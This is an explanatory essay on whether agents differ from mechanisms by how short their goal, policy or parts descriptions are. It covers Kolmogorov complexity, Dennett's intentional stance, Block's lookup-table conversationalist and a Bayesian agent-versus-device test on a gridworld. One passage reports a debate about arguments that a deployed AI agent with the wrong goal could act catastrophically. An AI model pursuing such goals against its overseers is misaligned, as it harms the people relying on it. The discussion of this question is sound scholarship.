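# Agent or Mechanism: Simple Policies, Complex Internals and the Problem of Obfuscated Programs

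## Three ways to describe the same system

People sort things into agents, which act for a purpose, and mechanisms, which merely run. A chess opponent seems to be an agent and a wall clock a mechanism, though physics governs both. According to one family of views in philosophy and computer science, an agent is a system that is easiest to predict from a short statement of what it does or aims at, while a mechanism is easiest to predict from an account of its parts. Much of this work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as rational and as having beliefs and desires. Researchers have since written several mathematical versions of the idea, and these do not all compare the same things.

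### A thermostat, a clock and a chess program

We can describe a thermostat, a spring-driven clock or a chess program on a laptop in three ways. A goal description gives the outcome the system brings about, and the reader has to work out its actions from that. A policy description gives the rule for its actions. A parts description lists its components and explains how each changes the next.

| | Goal description | Policy description | Parts description |
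|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | It keeps the room near 20 degrees | Heat when the room is below 20 degrees | A strip of two metals bends as it cools, closes an electrical contact and starts the boiler |
| Clock | It tries to show the right time | The minute hand turns once an hour, the hour hand once in twelve | A mainspring drives a train of gears, and a swinging balance wheel lets the train advance one tooth at a time |
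| Chess program | It tries to win at chess | For every sequence of moves so far, the reply it makes | Search code, stored numbers for judging positions, and the processor that runs them |

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its goal is about as simple to describe as its policy, which is a reactive rule. People have long disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent at all, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, cite authors on both sides.

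The goal description works badly for the clock. If the clock were trying to show the right time, a slow clock would catch up, and a clock carried from London to New York would move its own hands back five hours. The policy description avoids these errors and gives the position of the hands at any moment in a single line. But it does not help an owner who wants to know when the clock will stop or why it loses time in a cold room. Answering those questions requires a description of the parts, so the shortest useful description depends partly on what the observer wants to predict.

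For the chess program, the goal is the most useful description. Knowing that the program tries to win, an ordinary player can predict that it will take an undefended queen and beat a beginner, without reading any of its code. However, the player must know the rules of chess and be able to find good moves, and the goal does not determine which move the program will play when several are equally good. Orseau and colleagues give a similar example, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which is a neural network that plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a long list of numerical weights that look arbitrary, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words.

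### Policies, causal chains and tables

In the exact sense a policy is the rule that gives a system's action, or the odds of each action, for every history of inputs, however the system computes it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, call this the agent function. They keep it apart from the agent program, the concrete implementation that runs inside a physical system. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, likewise treat a policy as a model of what an agent does in each state and not of the processes that produce the behaviour. A chess program that searches millions of positions and one that has memorised the very same replies therefore have the same policy. (In machine learning a "policy network" is often just one component. If the program also searches, its policy in the sense used here belongs to network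 and search together.)

The two chess programs differ in their internal causal chain, the sequence of causes inside the system that leads from an input to an action. In the thermostat, cool air bends a strip, which closes a contact, which lights the boiler. Philosophers of science have a closely related notion of mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* gives Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition of a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour by "the interaction of parts according to direct causal laws".

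The program that has memorised its replies is a lookup table, a system that stores an action for every possible input history and computes nothing else. With P possible inputs at each step and a lifetime of T steps, the table needs P + P² + … + Pᵀ entries, according to Alex's Notes, a reader's online notes on Russell and Norvig's textbook. For a thermostat that takes one reading an hour for a single day, either "below 20" or "not below 20", the table has 33,554,430 rows, all of which follow from the one-line rule. For chess, Alex's Notes puts the number of entries at 10¹⁵⁰, against fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms in the known universe, so nobody will ever build that table. Alex Altair, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), calls a table "in some sense the longest description of a given behavior".

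### How to measure a description

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to state it in a fixed language, and the length of its shortest description is its Kolmogorov complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the complexity of a string of digits as the length of the shortest program, counting any data it reads, that prints the string and then halts.

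Compare these two strings of eighteen bits:

- 010101010101010101
- 011001011010110101

The upper string can be described as "01, nine times". A version with a million repetitions would need a description only a few digits longer, because only the count changes. The lower string comes from *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), which gives it as an example of a random-looking string that may have no description much shorter than itself.

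Most strings are incompressible, because there are fewer short programs than long strings. Grünwald and Vitányi show that fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ strings can be shortened by more than k bits, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A string can still look random and be compressible. The digits of pi look random, for example, but a short program can print them endlessly.

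The complexity of a policy is likewise the length of the shortest program that returns the right action, or the right probability for each action, given any history. The thermostat's 33 million rows compress to a one-line program. If someone had filled in the rows by tossing a coin, the policy would almost certainly have no description much shorter than the table.

The measure depends on the choice of programming language, which limits its use for comparing agents and mechanisms. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, since a program can always begin with a translator from the other language. But the constant can be large, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* warns that it can have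 an important effect for short strings. The descriptions of a thermostat are short, so the choice of language alone may determine whether its goal or its policy is a few bits shorter. The theory gives no reason to treat that difference as meaningful.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity. A compression program such as gzip can find shorter descriptions, but in general there is no way to tell whether the best description so far is close to the shortest. An observer who has found only a long list of parts has therefore not shown that no short rule exists. In practice people compare the descriptions they have managed to find, so the result depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power.

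### The claim, and an ambiguity in it

In these terms, the view from the opening is that a system counts as an agent when its behavior is easier to predict from a description of its goal or policy than from a description of its parts.

The claim that a system is easier to describe by its policy than by its parts is informative only if it requires a wide margin or counts something besides description length, such as the time it takes to find a description and compute a prediction from it. Anyone with a complete description of the parts can simulate the system and read off what it does. A parts description plus a general-purpose simulator is therefore already a description of the policy, so the shortest policy description can be longer than the shortest parts description by at most the fixed length of the simulator. Measured in bits alone, the policy description is shorter or roughly the same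 length for every system, even a stone.

Even with a wide margin, the clock is a problem. Its policy fits in one line, while a description of its parts takes pages of gears and tooth counts, so if a short policy is enough, the clock is an agent. Most people who find the claim attractive presumably don't want that conclusion and mean a short goal rather than a short policy.

The literature does not settle which is meant, because different authors draw different contrasts. Orseau and colleagues contrast goal with policy. They formally define a "device" as a function from input and output histories to the probability of the next output, with no reference to components. Their Go example is looser, since a list of network weights is closer to a description of parts, although it may also be the shortest statement of the network's policy that anyone has. Russell and Norvig contrast policy with parts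 when they separate the agent function from the agent program. McGregor and colleagues contrast goal with parts by setting goals and beliefs against an internal state that produces the behaviour, and they stress that both explain the same behaviour of the same system.

The clock is an agent if we contrast policy with parts, but a mechanism if we contrast goal with policy. A short goal, a short description of the surroundings and a general planning method are together enough to generate a short policy, at least for a system that pursues the goal without many errors. The reverse does not hold, because a short policy need not come from any goal worth mentioning. Altair's example is the rule "stay against the left wall", which always reaches the end of a maze without loops but is not especially agent-like.

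*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to the goal-against-policy version, both involving short policies. The first concerns a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision. Its policy is already about as short as a description can be, so no goal could compress it further, and the test would miss the system even if it made the decision for a reason. The second concerns a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour is perfect for reducing the flow of water, so a test that looks only at what the system actually does may classify it as an agent. Both examples are simple, and they leave open how the comparison fares on something like chess, where the goal is far shorter than any list of replies.

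### Looking at behaviour and looking inside

Definitions of agency can also differ in what evidence counts. Under a behavioural definition, only the policy matters, so the chess program that searches and the version that has memorised the same moves are either both agents or both not. A structural definition is based on the program's internals, so it could count one as an agent and not the other.

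*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the technical companion to the paper by McGregor and colleagues, is strictly behavioural because it interprets only what an outsider could observe, not internal state. McGregor and colleagues report that, as a result, every system can be interpreted in terms of goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. They accept this because they regard such an interpretation as an option open to the observer and take no position on what a "true" agent would need. Russell and Norvig similarly write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

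Structural definitions specify what a system must contain to count as an agent. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent contains a world model (an internal structure from which the effects of actions can be predicted), a module that plans with it, and a representation of what the agent values. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires goals, persistent memory and a generator of policies. It excludes language models that keep no state between interactions, on the ground that they have no memory and pursue no goals from one interaction to the next. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) concerns partially observable Markov decision processes, which are problems in which one must choose actions while part of the situation stays hidden. Its method maps each internal state of a system to a set of beliefs about the hidden part, then checks whether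 the system updates those beliefs correctly and acts as well as they allow. This method falls between the camps because it depends on the system's internal states, but an observer still supplies the map and the problem.

*Behavior versus structure*, a short explanatory page, gives a practical reason to look inside a system. Agent-like behaviour on some inputs does not guarantee the same behaviour on others, whereas an agent-like structure does. The page compares a purely behavioural approach to behaviourism, the largely historical school of psychology that studied responses to stimuli and ignored the inner workings of the mind. This argument applies only to samples of behaviour, because a complete policy already covers every input. McGregor and colleagues assume an observer who knows, or at least has a model of, the system's response to every input. Real observers see a few responses and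 have to guess the rest, and knowing the system's internals can improve the guess.

The claim under examination doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because it depends partly on the system's policy and partly on how the system was built. Two systems that behave identically can therefore be classified differently, and the one with more complicated internals is more likely to count as an agent. Suppose a programmer obfuscates a digital thermostat's code, rewriting it as thousands of lines that compute the same function but are hard to understand. The policy still fits in one line, but a description of the parts is now very long, so the claim seems to make the thermostat an agent, though hardly anyone would think that scrambling the code had turned it into one.

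## Thought experiments about observers and hidden workings

Scrambling a thermostat's code changes what a reader can learn from the code, but not how the thermostat controls the heating. If scrambling turns a mechanism into an agent, then whether something is an agent must depend partly on who is reading its code. Philosophers and computer scientists debated this possibility long before anyone formalized the intentional stance mathematically, mostly by imagining observers who know far more or far less than we do.

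### Dennett's three stances

In "True Believers", a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett compared three ways of predicting what a thing will do. (*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 essay posted by jbkjr, goes through the chapter with long quotations.) In the physical stance, we use the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. This works very well for a falling stone. In principle it would work for people too, though nobody could gather the data or finish the calculation. In the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. We expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. That prediction fails if the clock breaks or is put in conditions it wasn't designed for, such as a bath of liquid helium.

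The intentional stance is usually the most useful way to predict a chess computer's moves. We treat the machine as rational, credit it with the beliefs it ought to have (the rules, the position on the board) and the desire it ought to have (to win), and work out what a rational player would do. This seldom yields a single move. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, remarks that the stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty.

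The stances only loosely match the three kinds of description. The physical stance requires a parts description and the intentional stance a goal description, but someone taking the design stance may use either a bare policy ("it rings at the set hour") or a diagram of working components. The clock fit poorly into a simple contrast between policy and parts, but it is an ordinary case for the design stance.

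Dennett was willing to credit a thermostat with half a dozen thin beliefs and desires. If we disconnected it from the boiler and wired it to a water tank or a train's throttle, the same internal states would be about water level or speed instead of temperature. A device with several ways of sensing temperature, or with general vision, is harder to reassign because the new surroundings would change its internal state. Dennett saw a continuous slope from such devices to people, with "no magic moment" at which real belief begins. On his account, a believer is just a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. We may then interpret some of the system's internal states as representations, but only because the stance has already worked.

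### Patterns that only some observers need

Dennett then imagined Martians to whom we are as simple as thermostats are to us. They predict every human movement from physics alone, without considering what anyone wants. If being a believer means being predictable from the intentional stance, and the Martians don't need that stance, we may seem to have beliefs only relative to less capable observers. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a pattern in our behaviour that is objectively there.

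*Real Patterns* is Dennett's attempt to explain what it means for a pattern to be "there". He used a program to print six frames of 900 dots each, in bars of ten black dots and then ten white, with random noise ranging from a few stray dots to enough to hide the bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A much shorter message can describe the cleanest frame as ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white, except for dots 57, 88 and a few more. In the noisiest frame the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars saves nothing, and Dennett declined to say that the pattern survives in it, although the same program produced it. By his criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

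Suppose we cut one of Dennett's noisier frames into groups of four bits and write each group as a hexadecimal digit. Because groups of four do not line up with bars of ten, a reader would take the page for random characters. Dennett says that in such cases the pattern was there all along but invisible to us. By the same reasoning, a programmer who scrambles the thermostat's code hides a pattern from readers but neither destroys it nor adds a new one.

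Two observers can also rely on different real patterns in the same data. Dennett's Jones bets on the next dot using the simple bar pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found further order in what Jones calls noise, so he is wrong only about 5 percent of the time, but each bet takes him much more work. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no ground for calling only one of them right. He can therefore accept the Martians' physical account of us and still hold that our beliefs and desires are real.

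His most useful example is a chess computer inside the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick. A cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and every other cell goes off. Nothing on the grid is hidden and nothing happens by chance. Conway's rule allows patterns, on the order of 10¹³ cells in size, that work as general-purpose computers, and such a computer could play chess. An observer who recognises this can predict the next board position by working out White's best move, instead of updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The prediction may fail if the program plays badly or if debris drifts in and wrecks the machine.

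The example doesn't quite fit the criterion, which, as applied to the 900-dot frames, measures a pattern's reality in bits. In the Life world, the starting grid and one short rule already fix the whole future exactly, so the chess interpretation adds nothing to a complete description and mainly saves calculation. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects to the criterion on different grounds, arguing that the practice of data science undermines Dennett's reading of high-level models as compressed versions of low-level behaviour. Martínez and a co-author keep the link with compression but rebuild it on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one thing when given another.

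Compressibility does not make something an agent, since the bars are a real pattern but have no desires. Dennett must also claim that the pattern worth using is one of beliefs and desires. Whether it is worth using depends on how much the observer can calculate and how serious mistakes would be.

### Thermostats, light switches and complete listings

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a computer scientist who wanted to build intelligent machines, distinguished between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and when it is useful. It is legitimate if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. His example is a thermostat with only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should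 be OK. McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat is of modest benefit, but the same three beliefs apply to thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways.

He also applied the vocabulary to his own house when the upstairs got too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat had a false belief about the water. It turned out that neither did, and that the downstairs controller had tried to shut off the water but couldn't because a valve had stuck.

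According to McCarthy, ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even when we have its complete listing. We may be unable to observe the program's current state, and a simulation may run "a billion times too slow". Ascribing beliefs can also support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish. It may also help with debugging, since the ascribed beliefs are likely to be close to the structure the designer had in mind.

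He did not accept that internal complexity gives a machine beliefs. Cars are more complex than thermostats, he noted, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them. This is a reason not to count a scrambled thermostat as more of an agent than a tidy one. His criteria favour the simplest set of beliefs that accounts for what a system does, and for a stone that neither changes nor behaves, that set is empty.

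Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, went further and placed agenthood "in the mind of the programmer". On this definition, an agent is whatever someone chooses to analyse in terms of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments, so anything can count as one. For example, we may regard a light switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will, and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. We tell it our wishes by flicking it. This description is coherent, but it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply.

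Shoham accepted a programmer's use of a mental term only with a precise theory of the term, a demonstration that the machine component obeys the theory, and evidence that the theory helps in design or analysis. Engineers who design networks of processors meet all three conditions when they reason that processor B will hold back a message because B knows that A does not yet know the network is up. They could replace "knows" with statements about the states of the processors, but the statements would be complicated and the engineers would lose the intuition.

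Shoham says that calling a light switch an agent is useless because we know how the switch works. That can't be the whole explanation. A child who has never heard of a circuit can learn the switch's policy by flicking it twice, and describing what the switch wants would not shorten "up is on, down is off". The policy is a better description than a goal here, whatever anyone knows about the wiring. Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, defends the label even for systems this simple, because treating every component as an agent saves software designers from arguing over which ones qualify. That may be good engineering advice, but it means giving up on telling agents from mechanisms.

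### Is agency only the observer's ignorance?

Shoham's remark that the label stops being useful once we understand the mechanism suggests a more radical view, that the label may only ever have reflected our failure to understand. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, an online essay, defends roughly this view. A user whose program misbehaves senses a hostile mind, while the programmer who wrote it sees a bug. Characters in a video game look stupid once the player can predict them. Humans would be automatons "without a hint of agency" to Omega, the perfect predictor in a decision-theory puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

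One commenter learned to beat his friends at the fighting game Brawl by putting them in situations where he knew how they would react, until it felt like playing against the computer. Then the best player in his state did the same to him, and explained that he played "like a robot, in a bad way". Another commenter doubted that predictability was the problem, since these players were predictably wrong. If an expert could have predicted their moves because the moves were sensible, the word "robot" would probably not have come up.

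Dice pose a difficulty because nobody can predict a roll, yet hardly anyone takes dice for agents. The essay addresses this by distinguishing randomness from uncertainty. Knowing that each face comes up one time in six is a good prediction, and the essay holds that agency appears only where useful prediction fails altogether. On this view, a tornado that kept turning up wherever you fled would seem to be chasing you.

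In the exchange over the tornado, a critic answered that a tornado would not follow anybody by chance. If one did, despite every effort to escape, that would be evidence that something was steering it. A defender of the essay's view replied that your own running might disturb the air and draw the storm along, so that you would ascribe agency to the weather when the only agency present, if any, was yours. But this reply treats the ascription as a mistake. If agency were only the observer's failure to predict, the ascription would be correct, and the tornado would be an agent until the observer learned about air currents.

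A programmer in the thread offered a counterexample to the ignorance view. He had written a simulated robot that predictably finds and eats particles of virtual food. He knows exactly how it works and is "quite willing to say it has agency", if of a limited kind. Someone else suggested that AlphaGo's own programmers find it intelligent when they play against it. The robot is the better example because its programmer can predict its behaviour, whereas AlphaGo's programmers cannot foresee its moves, and an advocate of the ignorance view can point to that. Still, this is one person's use of the word "agency", and it would take experiments to find out how people in general use it.

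The essay is more plausible as a claim about psychology. One commenter suggested a weaker version, that we take unpredictability as a sign of agency when we don't know whether something is an agent. Another proposed that we attribute a mind to an agent when its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds that of its goal. This is very close to the claim that agents have simple goals and complicated parts, and the obfuscated thermostat is just as much of a problem for it, at least if every scrambled line counts toward the agent's complexity.

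The ignorance argument also conflates two reasons an observer may be unable to predict what a mechanism will do. The observer may lack facts about the mechanism, or may have all the facts but lack the computing power to use them. For example, a simple chess program considers each of its legal moves, each reply, and so on to a fixed depth, scores the final positions, and plays the move that guarantees the best score. The procedure fits on a page, and a beginning programmer can understand every line. Yet if each position offers thirty legal moves, looking six moves ahead means scoring 729 million positions. Someone who has read the code will therefore try to predict the next move the same way as someone who hasn't, by looking for a good move.

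An observer can understand a mechanism completely and still rely on its goal to predict what it will do. Dennett's chess player in the Life world is one example. McCarthy gave a more extreme one, in which robots live in that world and know its rule and the starting position of everything. Since a simulation of their world runs slower than the world itself, they never catch up with the present, let alone see the future. No fast method can work for every configuration either, because a robot could use it to predict its own next act and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without a proof, that a robot competing with the others would need programs that ascribe beliefs and purposes to them.

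The remaining case is an observer with unlimited computing power. The 2021 essay on Dennett accepts that a fully understood system "stops looking like 'an agent'", though one might still model it as one to save time. Dennett's Martians wouldn't need the concept either. But a pattern can exist even if they don't need it, and the behaviour they calculate atom by atom is the same behaviour we predict from goals.

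### Knowing the end without knowing the steps

Knowing an agent's goal often lets us predict the outcome of its actions without predicting the actions themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave the example in 2008 of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict each turn, but he can predict that the car will reach the airport. Similarly, an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can be nearly certain that he will lose, even though he can't foresee each of the grandmaster's moves. If he could, he would be able to play as well himself.

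This separates a strong player from dice, whose rolls an observer cannot predict and whose total is not part of any plan, and from a clock, whose every step is as predictable as its final position. It does not separate agents from everything else, because a marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom whatever path it takes. A commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* dealt with such cases by requiring that the system spend its own energy to reach the end state. This excludes iron filings that follow a magnet but not a dog that follows its master. But a wind-up clock also spends energy, so this cannot be the only requirement.

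In *Relative Abstracted Agency*, Audere arranges the ways of predicting a system on a scale, from considering only its goals to considering only its workings. Where an observer falls on the scale depends on how much information is available and on whether the observer or the system is the better predictor or strategist.

| Strategy | What the observer relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminalizing | The outcomes the target prefers, with few predictions about its steps | An amateur predicts the result of a game against the chess program Stockfish |
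| Projecting | The moves the observer would make with the target's goals and resources | A competent player faces a weakened Stockfish |
| Psychologizing | The same, corrected for the target's known habits and flaws | Garry Kasparov gives up material to steer the computer Deep Blue into positions it handles badly |
| Mechanizing | A model of the target's particular processes, with little attention to goals | A biologist predicts a jellyfish |
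| Simulating | A faithful copy of the target, run forward | Omega predicts anything |

Stockfish appears twice because the scale measures a relation between the observer and the target. The best strategy for predicting Stockfish changes as the amateur improves or as someone turns down the program's strength. Audere also proposes a way to measure how much of an agent a target is for a given observer. Suppose the observer can have one yes-or-no question answered, either about the target's goals or about its physical state. The measure is the value of the answer about goals divided by the value of the answer about physical state. A rock should score below one, and a machine far cleverer than the observer should score above one.

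Readers found gaps in this. One asked how to separate questions about goals from questions about physical state. The same reader understood why psychologizing suits a cat that meows at a glass wall instead of walking around it to the food, but could not see how to formalize that. The ratio is also undefined for a predictor that already knows everything, because it gains nothing from either answer and the result is zero divided by zero. For someone meeting the thermostat for the first time, obfuscation raises the score by making the code harder to read. One more fact about the code is then of almost no use, while "does it keep the room warm?" remains a good question.

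That result is harmless if the score measures only which strategy works best for a given observer, but it becomes a problem when someone reads the score as a fact about the thermostat. Hallgren (2026), who surveys mathematical models of agency from robotics to biology, explicitly takes the first view. He treats attributing features such as memory to a system as a form of compression that a modeller chooses for its predictive power in a particular context.

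### A conversationalist made of stored answers

All of these proposals settle the matter by behaviour and an observer's means. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" gives an example meant to show that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Only finitely many hour-long typed conversations are possible, because a person can type only so many characters in an hour. In the example, programmers go through all of them and store in a machine those in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It does the same after each of the judge's replies, matching everything typed so far, until the hour is up.

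Block's machine would converse on any subject as sensibly as its programmers could manage, but only by looking things up. Block thought it had about as much intelligence of its own as a toaster. If he is right, two systems can have the same policy throughout an hour-long conversation even though only one of them is intelligent, and no test of the policy alone can distinguish them.

Nobody could build Block's machine, just as nobody could build a full lookup table for chess. Block answered that he was criticizing the definition of intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies, and that a definition has to fit imaginable cases as well as buildable ones.

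A more interesting reply concerns where the table came from. The earlier thermostat that takes one reading an hour for a day has a table of 33,554,430 rows. If someone filled in each row with a coin toss, the chance of getting the right table would be 1 in 2 to the power 33,554,430, a number with more than ten million digits. A correct table is therefore overwhelming evidence that whoever or whatever filled it in was following the rule. Likewise, a table of sensible conversation points to a process that could converse. The tornado's critic reasoned the same way when he told his opponent to "follow the improbability". Block did not dispute this, since he credited the machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers.

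The reply shows that behaviour is still evidence that something intelligent, or something able to achieve the same results, lies in the machine's history. But behaviour doesn't test whether the machine itself is intelligent. The source need not be a person, since, as Dennett points out in *Real Patterns*, natural selection preserves regularities of good design without anyone representing them. Birds' wings, for example, respect the principles of aerodynamics.

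By Dennett's standard, the table has beliefs for as long as the intentional stance predicts its behaviour, and many readers will count this against the standard. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher whom Dennett calls an "industrial-strength" realist, would recognise beliefs only if the pattern in behaviour also appeared as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett treats the existence of each pattern as a separate empirical claim and regards only the behavioural pattern as beyond doubt. McCarthy relied less on behaviour. He observed that a programmer who builds beliefs into a program has picked one of many ways to get the desired output, so the output alone cannot define beliefs. His own criteria considered how internal states change as well as what the machine does.

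### What the stance predicts in new situations

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on jbkjr's essay. He largely accepted the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency, but doubted that it could by itself support arguments about dangerous AI. Many of these arguments hold that a system will do something new and catastrophic once deployed *because* it is an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour, calling it an agent does not explain why it would cause a catastrophe. None of the observed cases that fit the stance involved a catastrophe, so their fit does not by itself show that the stance will also fit a case that does. Shah wanted additional support, such as details of the mechanism, the extrapolation of measured trends, or an analysis of which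 solutions a training process tends to favour.

jbkjr replied that we can demand more of an intentional model than a fit to past cases. We can require it to predict correctly in unfamiliar situations as well. A model that does so will have to mirror the causes that produce the behaviour as closely as possible, and building one takes assumptions about the system's architecture and training. On this view those assumptions supplement the stance. They explain why a goal description will go on working, while the stance still settles what we mean by calling something an agent. Shah agreed with all of that.

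The agreement concedes most of Shah's point, since only knowledge of the system's workings or origins now justifies the prediction. Block's machine shows how much difference that knowledge can make. For sixty minutes, the intentional stance predicts the machine as well as it predicts a person. In the sixty-first minute, the machine has nothing left to print, while a person would go on talking. The judge could not tell from any record of the first hour which of the two to expect.

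## Comparing goal and input-output descriptions by probability

An observer who has only a record of a system's behaviour can still ask which kind of description would have predicted it better. Orseau and colleagues consider a mechanical observer watching a system that receives an input and produces an output at every step. They compute the probability, from this observer's point of view, that the system is an agent rather than what they call a device.

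### Scoring a description by its predictions

A description's score is the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose a triangle can move in four directions and goes up three times in a row. Someone who gave "up" a probability of 0.9 each time scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Someone who thought all four directions equally likely scores 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.016. Confident predictions score well when they come true and very badly when they don't.

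The observer doesn't know in advance which rule or goal to try, so it averages over many. On the device side, each candidate d is a function that gives the probability of every possible output after any history of inputs and outputs. Each candidate starts with a weight w(d), and the weights add up to one. The score of the whole set is

D = Σ w(d) × (probability that d gives to the observed outputs, given the inputs).

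As the record grows, Bayes' rule gives more weight to candidates that predict well, so the weighted average soon predicts almost as well as the best candidate in the set.

On the agent side, each candidate is a goal, written as a reward function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every history. Given a goal and a model of the surroundings, the observer works out which actions would bring the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Real systems make mistakes, so the observer assumes that the system takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. It doesn't know the error rate ε either, and averages over every value from 0 to 1. If there is always a single best action and three others, a system that takes the best one n times in T steps scores

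1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, n) × 3^(T − n)],

where C(T, n) is the number of ways to choose n steps out of T. Twenty best actions in a row score 1 in 21, and a single mistake among the twenty lowers that to 1 in 1,260. Someone guessing at random would get all twenty right about once in a trillion tries. The weighted average of these scores over all the goals is G.

Orseau and colleagues give the two sides equal prior probability, one half each. Bayes' rule then gives

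P(agent | record) = G / (G + D).

A "device" here describes a policy, not its parts, so scrambling a thermostat's code changes neither G nor D. The method therefore doesn't reclassify the scrambled thermostat as an agent, but it also can't test any claim about complicated parts.

### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a gridworld, a small map of square cells on which a triangle moves up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it. The map has a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon in fixed positions, and the only possible goals are to reach a particular one of these. The devices react to the last move and to the cell in front of the triangle, which may be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. This gives 4 × 6 = 24 situations. With four possible reactions in each, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The average also covers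 devices that react partly at random.

The goal descriptions use the whole map and the triangle's position, while a device depends only on the cell ahead and the last move. If the goal descriptions do better than the devices, that is therefore evidence only against rules with this limited information, not against every possible input-output rule. The researchers also chose the paths themselves to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so the results show how the method works more than they test it.

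The scores are tiny, so the paper gives their negative natural logarithms, where a lower number means a better prediction. Dividing these logarithms by 0.693 gives the number of bits that an ideal code based on the description being scored would need to record the moves.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
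| Detour to the blue balloon, 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changing goals midway | 64.49 | 30.30 if goals may change, 92.14 if not | Agent if goals may change, otherwise device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the straight path, the device side gave the observed moves a probability of e^−18.16, about 1 in 77 million, and the agent side gave them e^−11.31, about 1 in 82,000. The exponents differ by 6.85, so the odds favour "agent" by e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, which is a probability of 0.999. The goal description takes about 16 bits and the device description about 26. Orseau and colleagues note that a device description is still fairly simple here, since a triangle moving in a straight line mostly repeats its last move.

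On the detour, the triangle takes nearly twice as many steps as necessary, yet the odds in favour of "agent" rise to about 98,000 to 1. The researchers explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the clumsy route. The odds also depend on how much the observer has seen, because a small advantage per step adds up over 66 steps. The odds measure how confident the observer should be that one description predicts better, so they don't show that the wandering triangle is a hundred times more of an agent than the efficient one.

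The score for circling can be roughly reconstructed by hand. A triangle that turns at every step meets the same four situations repeatedly. The device side gives six identical reactions in one situation a probability of 1 in 84, and seven a probability of 1 in 120. Over 25 steps, three situations come up six times and one comes up seven times, so the total probability is 1 in 84 × 84 × 84 × 120. Its negative logarithm is 18.1, close to the reported 18.01. The device side initially treats all reactions in a situation as equally likely, but after a few repetitions it gives the repeated reaction a high probability. No balloon goal makes the reactions similarly predictable, because the triangle never gets closer to a balloon.

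Following walls gives a similar result. (For circling and wall-following, the final probabilities in the paper don't quite match the scores in the table, but they also favour the device.) Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but think this loses its appeal once we see the rule "turn when there is a wall in front". The calculation doesn't compare the rule with a desire to avoid walls, because that was not one of the four goals. It shows only that the rule predicts better than a desire for balloons.

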